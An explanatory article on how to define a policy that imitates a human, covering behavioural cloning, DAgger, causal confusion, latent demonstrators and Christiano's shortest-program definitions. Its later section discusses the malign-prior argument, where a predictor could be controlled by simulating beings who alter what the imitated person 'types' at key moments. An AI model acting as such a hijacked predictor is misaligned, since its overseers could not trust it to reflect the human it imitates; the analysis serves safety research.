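# How to define a policy that imitates a human's choices

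## Imitating a person as matching a probability distribution

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of someone acting. A driving program can learn this way from a human driver's steering, and a language model from text that people wrote. The method is also attractive for AI safety, because a machine that does what a careful person would do ought to be roughly as safe as that person. The usual short description of such a machine is that it outputs each action with about the same probability as the human would, since people do not always act the same way even in the same circumstances. But two machines can both fit this description and still behave quite differently.

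### Actions, histories and policies

Time runs in steps. At step t someone outputs an action aₜ, and the surroundings return an observation oₜ. In a conversation the actions are one party's replies and the observations are the other party's messages. The history hₜ is the full record up to the moment of choice:

hₜ = a₁o₁ a₂o₂ … aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁

(An opening message, which arrives before any action, can go into a step zero with an empty action.) A policy π is a rule that gives, for every possible history, a probability for each possible next action:

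π(aₜ | hₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The demonstrator is the human, or group of humans, whose policy πᵈ the machine should match, and the imitator is the machine, with policy πⁱ. These terms come from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which lets a policy depend on the entire history. A demonstrator can therefore change habits halfway through, or refer on a Friday to a remark from Monday.

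Much of the field works with a narrower class of policies, called memoryless, which depend only on the current state. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, define a memoryless policy as one that assigns the same action probabilities after any two histories ending in the same state. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a standard assumption in imitation learning and shows that it lets the probability of a series of actions, given the states, be written as a product with one factor per state.

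### Randomness in the person, ignorance in the imitator

If you flip an unfamiliar coin a few times, you still cannot say how the next flip will land, for two reasons. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses this example to distinguish them. Flips are random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however many times you flip the coin. You also do not know whether the coin is fair or slightly biased, which is epistemic uncertainty, and more flips would reduce it.

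Both kinds occur in imitation. The person may choose at random, or they may follow a deterministic policy that the imitator can't identify from its data. For example, if someone always names red as their favourite colour, an imitator with no record of their answers may still have no better option than to give each colour equal probability.

The standard way to handle the ignorance is a Bayesian mixture. Take a list of candidate policies and give each a positive prior weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of what the candidates predict:

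ξ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) π(a | h), summed over the candidates π

Here w(π | h) is the posterior, the weight that a candidate has once the data are in. It is proportional to the prior weight times the probability that the candidate gave to what the demonstrator did:

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ), multiplied over the past steps k at which the demonstrator acted

Suppose two candidates each have prior weight 1/2. One always outputs red, and the other outputs red or blue with equal probability each time, independently of earlier outputs. The mixture initially gives red a probability of 3/4. After the demonstrator chooses red once, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of red rises to 5/6. After ten reds, the second candidate's weight is 1/1025. A single blue would permanently reduce the always-red candidate's weight to zero.

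The restriction to steps at which the demonstrator acted comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose imitator shares the work with the human. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that averaging also hides the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A prediction of 1/2 may mean that the person chooses at random, or that the person is equally likely to be either of two entirely predictable people who would choose differently.

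### From single actions to whole transcripts

A transcript is a complete record of actions and observations over n steps. To get its probability, multiply the probability of each item given everything before it, which is the chain rule:

P(a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) × μ(oₜ | hₜaₜ), multiplied over t = 1 to n

The symbol μ stands for the environment, which produces the observations. The formula depends only on the policy and the environment. If two policies assign the same probabilities to the next action after every history, they therefore give every possible transcript the same probability in the same environment. So matching the conditional probabilities given the full history also matches the joint distribution, which is the set of probabilities of whole sequences.

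Main and Randour prove that two policies produce the same distribution over transcripts, whatever the other player does, exactly when they agree on all histories that can arise under them. They can differ in any way on other histories. An imitator could therefore reproduce a person's transcripts perfectly and still behave arbitrarily on a history that the person would never have produced, such as one containing an earlier mistake by the imitator.

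A marginal distribution, by contrast, gives the probabilities of one answer taken alone. Many joint distributions share the same marginals.

### The favourite colour

Suppose someone asks a person for their favourite colour twice. The person has no settled preference, so they toss a coin to choose between red and blue before the first answer, and give the same answer the second time. A memoryless imitator receives the same question both times and tosses the coin again each time, so its two answers can differ.

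| First answer, second answer | Person | Memoryless imitator |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| red, blue | 0 | 1/4 |
| blue, red | 0 | 1/4 |
| blue, blue | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The person and the imitator each give red half the time on the first answer and half the time on the second, so no test of single answers can tell them apart. But the person's two answers agree with probability 1, and the imitator's with probability 1/2. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to turn a joint prediction into a prediction of the second answer given the first. By the same rule, the probability of a second red after a first red is 1 for the person and 1/2 for the imitator.

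A policy can describe the person's behaviour without any special provision for the secret coin toss. It gives red and blue probability 1/2 each when the history contains no earlier answer, and otherwise repeats the earlier answer with probability 1. By Kuhn's theorem, a classic result in game theory, this translation works in general. A player can randomise once, by drawing a complete plan before the game and following it, or can randomise at each move. If the player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget past observations or moves, either method can produce any behaviour the other can.

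Without recall the equivalence fails, and the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) proves this with a one-player game that has the same structure as the colour question. Suppose a forgetful player says red with probability p the first time and q the second time. The sequence "red, blue" then has probability p(1−q), which is zero only if p = 0 or q = 1. But if p = 0, "red, red" never happens, and if q = 1, "blue, blue" never happens. So a memoryless imitator can't match the person's column in the table, whatever probabilities it uses.

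*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin that lands either always heads or always tails, each case being equally likely. One flip is 50/50 for both coins, but two flips of the second coin always match. The second coin therefore has the same table of joint probabilities as our colour-picking person, although here the probabilities come only from not knowing which coin one holds. We cannot tell from one conversation whether a person chose red by a coin toss at the start or has preferred it since childhood. We might be able to tell from a second conversation, if the coin-tosser tosses again.

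A check of single answers can miss large differences in the probabilities of longer sequences. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two predictors that both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any one coin toss. The first treats the tosses as independent. The second gives a probability of 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. The probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first predictor and 1 in 3 under the second.

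The gap also appears in trained neural networks. Osband and colleagues tested seven methods, most of them designed to represent uncertainty, on artificial classification problems. All seven had an accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6% and an error on single predictions between 0.122 and 0.130. The error on ten predictions at once ranged from 0.947 for the best method to 1.375 for the worst. These problems were small, with two-dimensional inputs, and far from imitating a person, but the results show that methods with nearly equal marginal scores can have very different joint scores.

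### Measuring how close an imitator is

The error in those experiments is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the most common measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over transcripts x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Let P be the person and Q the memoryless imitator in the colour example. P gives positive probability to two transcripts, and each contributes 1/2 × log₂(2), so KL(P‖Q) is 1 bit. In the other direction, the imitator sometimes says "red, blue", which has probability zero under P, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

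Total variation distance does not depend on the order:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In the example, that event is the two answers agreeing, and the distance is 1/2.

The importance of the order in KL divergence appears when a second imitator joins the comparison, one that always says red.

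| Imitator | KL(person‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖person) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses anew each time | 1 bit | infinite | 1/2 |
| Always says red | infinite | 1 bit | 1/2 |

KL(person‖imitator) is large when the imitator rarely or never does something that the person does, while KL(imitator‖person) is large when the imitator does something that the person would hardly ever do. The total variation distance from the person is the same for the two imitators.

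The infinite value arises only because some probabilities are exactly zero. If the person contradicts the first answer one time in a hundred, the top row becomes 0.92 bits, 2.33 bits and 0.49.

Training usually minimises the first direction, KL(demonstrator‖imitator). *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, minimises the divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the imitator's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) examines demonstrators who have several distinct ways of doing a task. In its experiments, minimising the first direction produced imitators that blended these ways, sometimes unsafely, while minimising the reverse direction produced imitators that settled on one. If drivers pass an obstacle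 on the left or on the right, an imitator that blends the two steers into the obstacle. Settling on one side avoids the crash, but the imitator then no longer matches the drivers' probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also use the reverse direction, proving their bound for KL(imitator‖demonstrator), because a small value means that the imitator is unlikely to cause events that the demonstrator would not.

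The length of the transcript matters as much as the choice of measure. If the person is asked for their favourite colour ten times, the memoryless imitator's divergence from the person grows from 1 bit to 9, and the total variation grows from 0.5 to 0.998. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define total variation over the next k steps and note that it can never fall as k grows. They also restate a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins for Bayesian mixtures. If the true process is among the candidates, then with probability 1 the total variation between the mixture's predictions and the truth shrinks to zero, even over the whole infinite future. This condition, called realizability, is a strong one for human demonstrators, since nobody can write down a list that is sure to contain a real person's policy. The theorem also assumes that the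 data keep coming from the true process, which is no longer true once the imitator acts in the person's place.

### Four questions for any definition

Anyone defining an imitator has to settle four questions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the first three in an online discussion in 2019.

1. What are the probabilities conditional on? They may depend on the latest question alone, on the whole history, or on some part of it.
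2. Whom does the machine imitate, and for how long? It could be one person throughout, or a fresh draw from a group for every conversation, or even for every action.
3. What makes related answers cohere? A second answer can match the first because the first is in the history, or because both come from one hidden choice that stays in force.
4. How does the definition measure closeness? It has to fix whether single answers or whole transcripts count, over how many steps, and, for KL divergence, in which direction.

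## Behavioural cloning: acting on the present state or on the whole past

Behavioural cloning is the most widely used definition of an imitator. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. One records a person at work, splits the recordings into pairs of a state s and the action a that the person took in it, and fits a policy to the pairs. The fitted policy is the candidate that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is also the candidate with the smallest log loss:

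− Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over all steps of all recordings

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. With a small number of states, the probabilities can be found by counting. If a driver turned left on 30 of 100 visits to a junction, the fitted probability of a left turn there is 0.3. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so a neural network replaces the counting and gives similar images similar probabilities.

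Language models are trained with the same loss, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. The objective is also nearly the same in robotics. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Memory Palace*, maximise the same likelihood, although the policy's input may be a stack of past observations and its output a chunk of several movements.

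The loss is computed one action at a time, but minimising it also finds the candidate policy that best fits whole transcripts, because the environment's factors in the chain rule are the same for every candidate. In the standard definition, however, every candidate depends only on the current state, and even the best one may fit the transcripts poorly.

### What the state leaves out

A policy that looks only at the present state loses nothing if that state contains everything the person acts on. Someone playing noughts and crosses, for example, may care only about the marks on the board, not the order in which they appeared. The probability that they make each move is then the same given the board as given the full history, so a policy that exactly matches their probabilities given the board also reproduces their play over whole games.

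If the person also acts on something outside the state, the best fit is an average over the histories that lead to it:

π(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) πᵈ(a | h), summed over the histories h that end in state s

In the favourite-colour example, this average is 1/2 for red and 1/2 for blue on both occasions, which is why the memoryless imitator can give contradictory answers.

Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the recordings. A single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, but two frames do. In other cases the information isn't in the recordings at all. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes according to how much grip the tyres have, which no sensor measures directly. A policy given only the car's speed and position cannot in general match this driver on every surface,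 however many recordings it is trained on.

### How errors compound

Even when the state is complete, a policy fitted to finite data will make some mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much these can cost over T steps. Suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

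T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the imitator can err, since the probability of leaving the demonstrator's path at some point is at most Tε. The other comes from what can happen after that, because the imitator is then in states that the recordings may not cover, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, whereas the expected cost would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

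Mistakes can actually grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for the number of mistakes made by a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program errs once in a thousand times when given the correct previous item, it can make about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it must use its own previous output instead.

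The same paper introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which works as follows:

1. Fit a policy to the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new policy to all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the policies falls short of the demonstrator by at most about uTε plus a constant. ε is the lowest error rate that any candidate achieves on the states collected over those rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin all the later steps, u can be as large as T, and the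 guarantee is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track, using a human player as the demonstrator. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings had no examples of getting unstuck.

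DAgger also measures closeness to the demonstrator differently from cloning, using errors in the situations that the imitator gets into rather than those that the demonstrator gets into. This deals with histories that the person would never have produced. But the person has to be available to answer questions about the imitator's situations, and the task has to restart for every round, which Cohen and colleagues' theorems do not require.

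### Log loss and the length of the task

For more than a decade, researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic for policies fitted by log loss. They start with the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole transcripts, measured as a squared Hellinger distance:

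D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over transcripts x

Suppose that there are M candidate policies, that the demonstrator's policy is one of them, and that there are N recordings. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / N

The length of the task, T, does not appear in this bound. For a million candidates, a thousand recordings and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.037, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.19, whether the transcripts have ten steps or ten thousand. But the number of candidates, M, may grow with T. If the imitator uses a separate policy for each step, with nothing shared between them, log M is proportional to T. Using a single network at every step avoids this growth.

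The bound has different implications for performance depending on whether the demonstrator acts at random. For a deterministic demonstrator, the loss in total reward is at most 4R times D², where R is the range of the total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, so a task twice as long needs twice as many recordings for the same loss, rather than four times as many as in the older analysis.

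The proof avoids compounding errors by comparing whole runs. The demonstrator acts, and at every step one checks whether the imitator would have done the same. The probability that they agree at every step would be the same if the imitator acted and the demonstrator were checked against it, because the runs on which they agree throughout are the same in both cases. One can therefore measure this probability on the demonstrator's recordings without considering which states the imitator would have reached.

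Real people are not deterministic, and for random demonstrators the loss in reward depends on D rather than D², so it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Foster and colleagues prove that some tasks need a number of recordings proportional to T², even if the imitator can question the demonstrator as in DAgger. The number is again proportional to T if no single action makes much difference to the total reward.

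All of this depends on realizability, which held in the experiments because each imitator was a network of the same design as the network it copied. Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did increase it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the demonstrating network itself had to become more complex as the sequences grew. A T² term can return if every candidate disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at some small fraction of steps, as usually happens when the person acts on things that the state leaves out.

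### Adding the past

One fix is to give the imitator the past as well, by fitting π(a | h) instead of π(a | s). A policy that exactly matched the person's choices given the full history would reproduce all their transcripts. But for years, researchers who tried this often found that the extra information made their imitators worse.

de Haan and colleagues call the problem causal misidentification, and it is now better known as causal confusion. Their illustration is a car with a light on the dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it then brakes only if the light is already on. An imitator with the dashboard masked has to attend to the pedestrian instead.

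To test this, they added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained networks of identical design on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition. All the networks reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks had to act, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower error on the held-out demonstrations but scored lower in the game.

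De Haan and colleagues also reprint results by Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance (higher is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

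Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such failures to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. They call a policy that always does this a copycat. If a driver waits at a red light for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50, a copycat predicts the driver's action correctly at 99% of the steps. But when the copycat drives, it never pulls away, so it never produces the driver's transcript, and its total variation distance from the driver is 1. Wen and colleagues expect copycats where a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can work out the previous action from its input.

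Wen and colleagues looked for the effect in six simulated robot tasks, with a trained program as the demonstrator and an imitator that could not see velocities. An imitator that sees two frames can estimate velocity, but it can also work out the last action. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's error was eight times as large on the demonstrator's actions as on the two-frame imitator's, so the imitator was much more repetitive than the demonstrator.

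Their remedy trains the imitator against a second network, which tries to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation. The imitator has to remove whatever the second network could use, except for information that the next action would reveal anyway. The rewards on three of the tasks were:

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Demonstrator |
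|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks, but the two-frame imitators still performed far worse than the demonstrator. The most important result for a definition is that, on Hopper, a version of the remedy received more than twice the reward of the ordinary two-frame imitator, even though its error in predicting the demonstrator's next action was about ten times as large. A policy can therefore predict a person's next action more accurately on that person's own histories and still behave much worse.

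A different difficulty arises when the demonstrator knows something that the imitator has to find out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole round. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. The imitator only gets a signal after each pull, sometimes false, of whether that lever was correct. If it can use the whole history, it should eventually find the correct lever.

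Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the signal is false 40% of the time. The imitator pulls a lever at random and the signal is negative. A cloned policy treats this pull as if the demonstrator had made it, and the demonstrator rarely pulls a wrong lever, so by Bayes' rule the policy gives the lever a 93% probability of being correct. If the imitator treated its own pull as an intervention, the probability would fall from 20% to 14%. The cloned policy will very likely pull the same lever again. That pull multiplies the lever's odds against each of the others by 76, while another negative signal reduces them by only a third.

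In the simulations, cloned imitators of this kind kept pulling their first lever and were right one time in five, even after 2,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. The imitators applied Bayes' rule exactly, so a shortage of data or poor training can't explain it. Cloning worked for other settings of the two error rates, and a small change in either rate could determine whether it worked. Imitators that did not count their own pulls as evidence matched the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information.

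Trained networks showed a similar pattern. In one task a simulated animal had to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator could see, while the imitator learned only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving the imitator a history of five steps lowered the reward of cloning but did not cause a sharp drop for DAgger. The paper's theorems explain why early mistakes matter so much for cloning. The bound on cloning's long-run gap in average reward adds up the errors from the first step, and in some tasks the gap is that large. For imitators trained on their own runs, the gap depends only on the error that remains in the long run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during a run.

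### Longer histories in recent robotics

The experiments by Wen and by Swamy used histories of two and five steps. Robotics researchers now want much longer ones, because many tasks are impossible without memory. *BPP* (2026), for example, uses four real and three simulated tasks that all require memory. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) proposes ways to extend the history to up to 80 steps. A diffusion policy refines random noise in stages into actions, usually a chunk of several at once.

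*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour as risks of using the whole past, and adds that doing so naively takes more data than robot projects usually have. Researchers are now more selective about the past they use. *DSSP* (2026) describes several approaches, including picking out a few key frames, compressing the history into a running summary, and training the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones.

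Opinion on whether a policy should use the previous action has also shifted. Wen and colleagues tried to remove most information about it from the policy. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) starts from recent actions, rather than random noise, to generate the next ones, because recent and next actions are usually very similar.

Defining the imitator's policy on key frames or summaries is a compromise between using only the current state and using the full history. The imitator can stay consistent only with the parts of the past that the key frames or summaries keep. If they leave out an earlier exchange in which it answered "red", it may answer "blue" when asked the same question again.

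### Several demonstrators at once

Recordings often come from more than one person, and the log loss does not distinguish between them. Suppose Anna and Ben each supply half the recordings of a car approaching a barrel in the middle of the road. Both make four small steering movements before they reach it, Anna always to the left and Ben always to the right. The camera image is too coarse to show the car drifting, so the state looks the same before each movement.

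The best policy based on the image alone steers left or right with probability 1/2 at every step. This produces 16 equally likely sequences, of which one is Anna's and one is Ben's. In six of them, two left movements and two right movements cancel out and the car hits the barrel. So the imitator drives like one of its demonstrators with probability 1/8 and crashes with probability 3/8, even though its probabilities at each step exactly match those in the pooled recordings.

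Giving the imitator its past movements solves this. It makes the first movement at random, and if it goes left, only Anna's recordings match, so it continues left. Its own first action is a good guide here, unlike in the game with the levers, because either side of the barrel is fine.

The more common remedy is a latent variable z that stands for the driver. The imitator draws z at the start and then follows π(a | s, z). For a single barrel, this gives the same transcripts as remembering past movements. The designer must also decide how long to keep z. An imitator that keeps z for the whole journey imitates one person throughout, but one that draws z again at every barrel will pass some on the left and some on the right, which neither Anna nor Ben would do.

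Not every latent variable has this effect. The policy of Zhu and colleagues also generates a hidden sequence before acting, but it generates a new one for each decision. It can therefore choose a side for one chunk of movements without blending the two, but consistency between chunks has to come from the observations. Bo and Ghassami avoid the random choice by defining the target as the action that the demonstrator would choose most often as the hidden variable varies. If 60% of the drivers were like Anna, this imitator would always go left.

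The same person can also switch between ways of behaving. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, consider people clearing blocks from a table. Some start with the red block and others with the green or the blue, and they may change their minds partway through. The latent variable x is the person's current intent. The model has two parts, a policy π(a | s, x) and a rule ζ(x′ | s, x) for how the intent changes. The training algorithm repeatedly infers the most probable sequence of intents behind each recording and updates the policy and the rule to fit.

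The designer has to list the possible intents, and the recordings normally do not show which intent was behind an action. Seo and Unhelkar point out that models with quite different intents can produce the same frequencies of states and actions. They therefore try to match the frequencies of intents as well, but the algorithm has to estimate those frequencies unless someone has labelled the recordings.

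## Christiano's definitions: the simplest program, the closest match and a fresh copy for each question

Quite different models can fit the same recordings of a person equally well, so a definition of an imitator needs a rule for choosing among them. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), suggested choosing the shortest program that fits the recordings. He later examined machines that copy their user as closely as their abilities allow, and a process that gives each question to a new copy of the same person.

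### The simplest program that fits the record

Christiano was looking for a goal to give a very capable AI without first writing down human values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he wrote that the result was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though it was not an adequate solution. *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), his short announcement of the idea, proposes taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful computers, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on.

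The emulation is a program that responds as the person would. To say which program that is, imagine the person in a closed room, or box, where everything they receive and everything they send out goes through a channel that keeps a record. If the inputs were x₁ … xₙ and the outputs y₁ … yₙ, the definition is

H = the shortest program p such that p(x₁ … xₖ) = yₖ for every k from 1 to n

The Kolmogorov complexity of a result is the length of the shortest program that produces it. H receives all the earlier inputs, so it can behave as though it remembers them. It does not mix several people together, because the record comes from one person.

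The definition specifies the shortest program because infinitely many programs reproduce any finite record. One of them behaves like the person up to the last recorded output and then types only the letter Q. That program should be longer than one without the exception, because the exception takes extra code. In a Bayesian mixture where each program's prior weight halves with every additional bit of length, a program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. That ratio stays the same as the record grows, provided both programs continue to fit it.

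A deterministic program can't express a person's randomness. Suppose the record contains one conversation with the coin-tossing person of the colour example, who said "red" twice. The shortest program that fits probably says "red" every time anyone runs it, while the person would toss the coin again in a new conversation. The usual repair is to let programs output probabilities and to choose the one with the smallest total of

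length of p in bits − Σ log₂ p(yₖ | the record before yₖ)

The second term is the log loss from behavioural cloning. A longer program now scores better only if it predicts the person better by enough to offset its extra length.

Christiano thinks the fragility of a human mind, which might seem a fatal problem for these definitions, makes the person easier to identify. A slightly wrong emulation could behave nothing like the person, but if small errors in a program lead to bad predictions, a modest amount of data will rule out the wrong programs.

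### When the shortest program is not the person

A program can predict a person very well without being a description of that person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, listed several ways this could happen. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mostly of that description, and we would have learned nothing about the person alone. It is also unclear what such a program would output for an input the person never received, because the person never receives it in the universe the program computes.

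Another hazard is that someone with far greater resources may be simulating the person. They could control the results of the experiment by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. Christiano also considered agents that follow timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of every copy and simulation of itself. Such an agent might work out that others are trying to define its behaviour, and then choose its outputs accordingly. He thought a different measure of complexity might remove individual hazards, but he saw no general solution.

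Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, works through a later version of Christiano's argument. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, is the Bayesian mixture of all programs with weights that fall with length. Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict what a person types next:

1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth and read off what that person types.
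3. Simulate the universe from its beginning and read off what that person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and read off what the person types in their simulation.

The prior doesn't account for how long a program runs. The beginning of the universe may be much simpler to describe than the present state of the Earth or of a room, so a program that simulates everything could be shorter than one that simulates only the person. But it also has to specify where in space and time to find the person's typing, which could take a long description. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, a program that reaches the typing through that universe could be shorter still. Xu compares this to a programming language in which every character outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language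 is to put an ordinary program in quotation marks and add one command that runs it.

All four programs can agree on the entire record and still disagree later. The inhabitants of the other universe might alter their simulation at a moment that matters to them, and the "person" would then type what they wanted. Xu guesses that it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe a simple universe that could produce such beings. Singling out an important prediction in our world takes a million bytes or more, whichever program one uses, so describing the other universe could add little to the total length.

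One possible fix is to penalise long computations as well as long programs. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses this fix using the example of a person who thinks in a sealed room for a year while a machine tries to predict what they will say at the end. According to the post, the fix may not work, because a program might reason about what simulators would do without simulating a whole universe, and such a program can be both short and fast.

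Researchers still disagree about how seriously to take the argument. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes an objection he once found convincing. If an ideal reasoner gives real weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, in which case the mixture is not wrong. Wyeth has since moved some way towards Christiano's view, while Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a 2016 version of the argument. The definition has a problem even if no simulators exist. It doesn't mention a person, so whether "shortest program that fits" refers to one depends on facts about physics and programming languages that nobody has checked.

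A definition that refers to the right person may still be useless to the machine that has to apply it. A commenter on Christiano's announcement assumed that the record consists of brain scans, and imagined replacing them with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the scans but nobody can feasibly reverse. H would then be defined by searching for scans that fit the code, and then for a program that explains those scans. This defines the same H, but a machine with limited computing power could conclude nothing about the person from it. Christiano replied that the machine could use the models people have of one another, or simply ask them. The commenter doubted that a machine could use people's models without first having a usable model of a person.

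### The copycat and the blocks

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, discusses a more practical imitator that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Christiano calls it a copycat, but unlike the copycats in the previous section, it does not repeat its own last action.

To make sense of "in its situation", Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the machine's. The user sees and knows things that the machine does not, but the machine has to predict the user's behaviour from its own sensors alone. If a task is too hard for the user to do by remote control, another AI can help, and the machine then imitates the pair.

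Imitation is appealing because a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. But real machines will be unable to match some human skills exactly, even if they surpass people at others, so the definition has to say which imperfect imitation is best. Christiano's example shows that this choice can go badly wrong.

A human trying to stack some blocks succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the human. If we treat the failures as identical, there are three possible outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The human's probabilities for these are 0.95, 0 and 0.05.

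| Robot | Probability of matching the human | Total variation | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 0.0025 | 0.95 | infinite | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The probability of matching is the chance that the human and the robot, acting independently, do the same thing in a trial. They match only when both fail, so the robot maximizes this probability by failing every time.

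For a robot that always fails, KL(robot‖human) has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and 3.0 nats are 4.3 bits.) If a robot ever stacks slowly, its divergence is infinite, because the human has zero probability of doing that. The human's fast stacks have probability zero under every policy the robot can follow, so KL(human‖robot) is infinite for all of these policies and can't be used to rank them.

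Total variation favors constant failure less than Christiano's description suggests. He writes that constant failure makes the robot hardest to tell from the human. No policy does better, but copying the human's success rate does equally well. In both cases, a judge who sees one trial and knows it is equally likely to come from the robot or the human can identify the source 97.5% of the time. If the robot always stacks slowly, the judge can identify the source every time.

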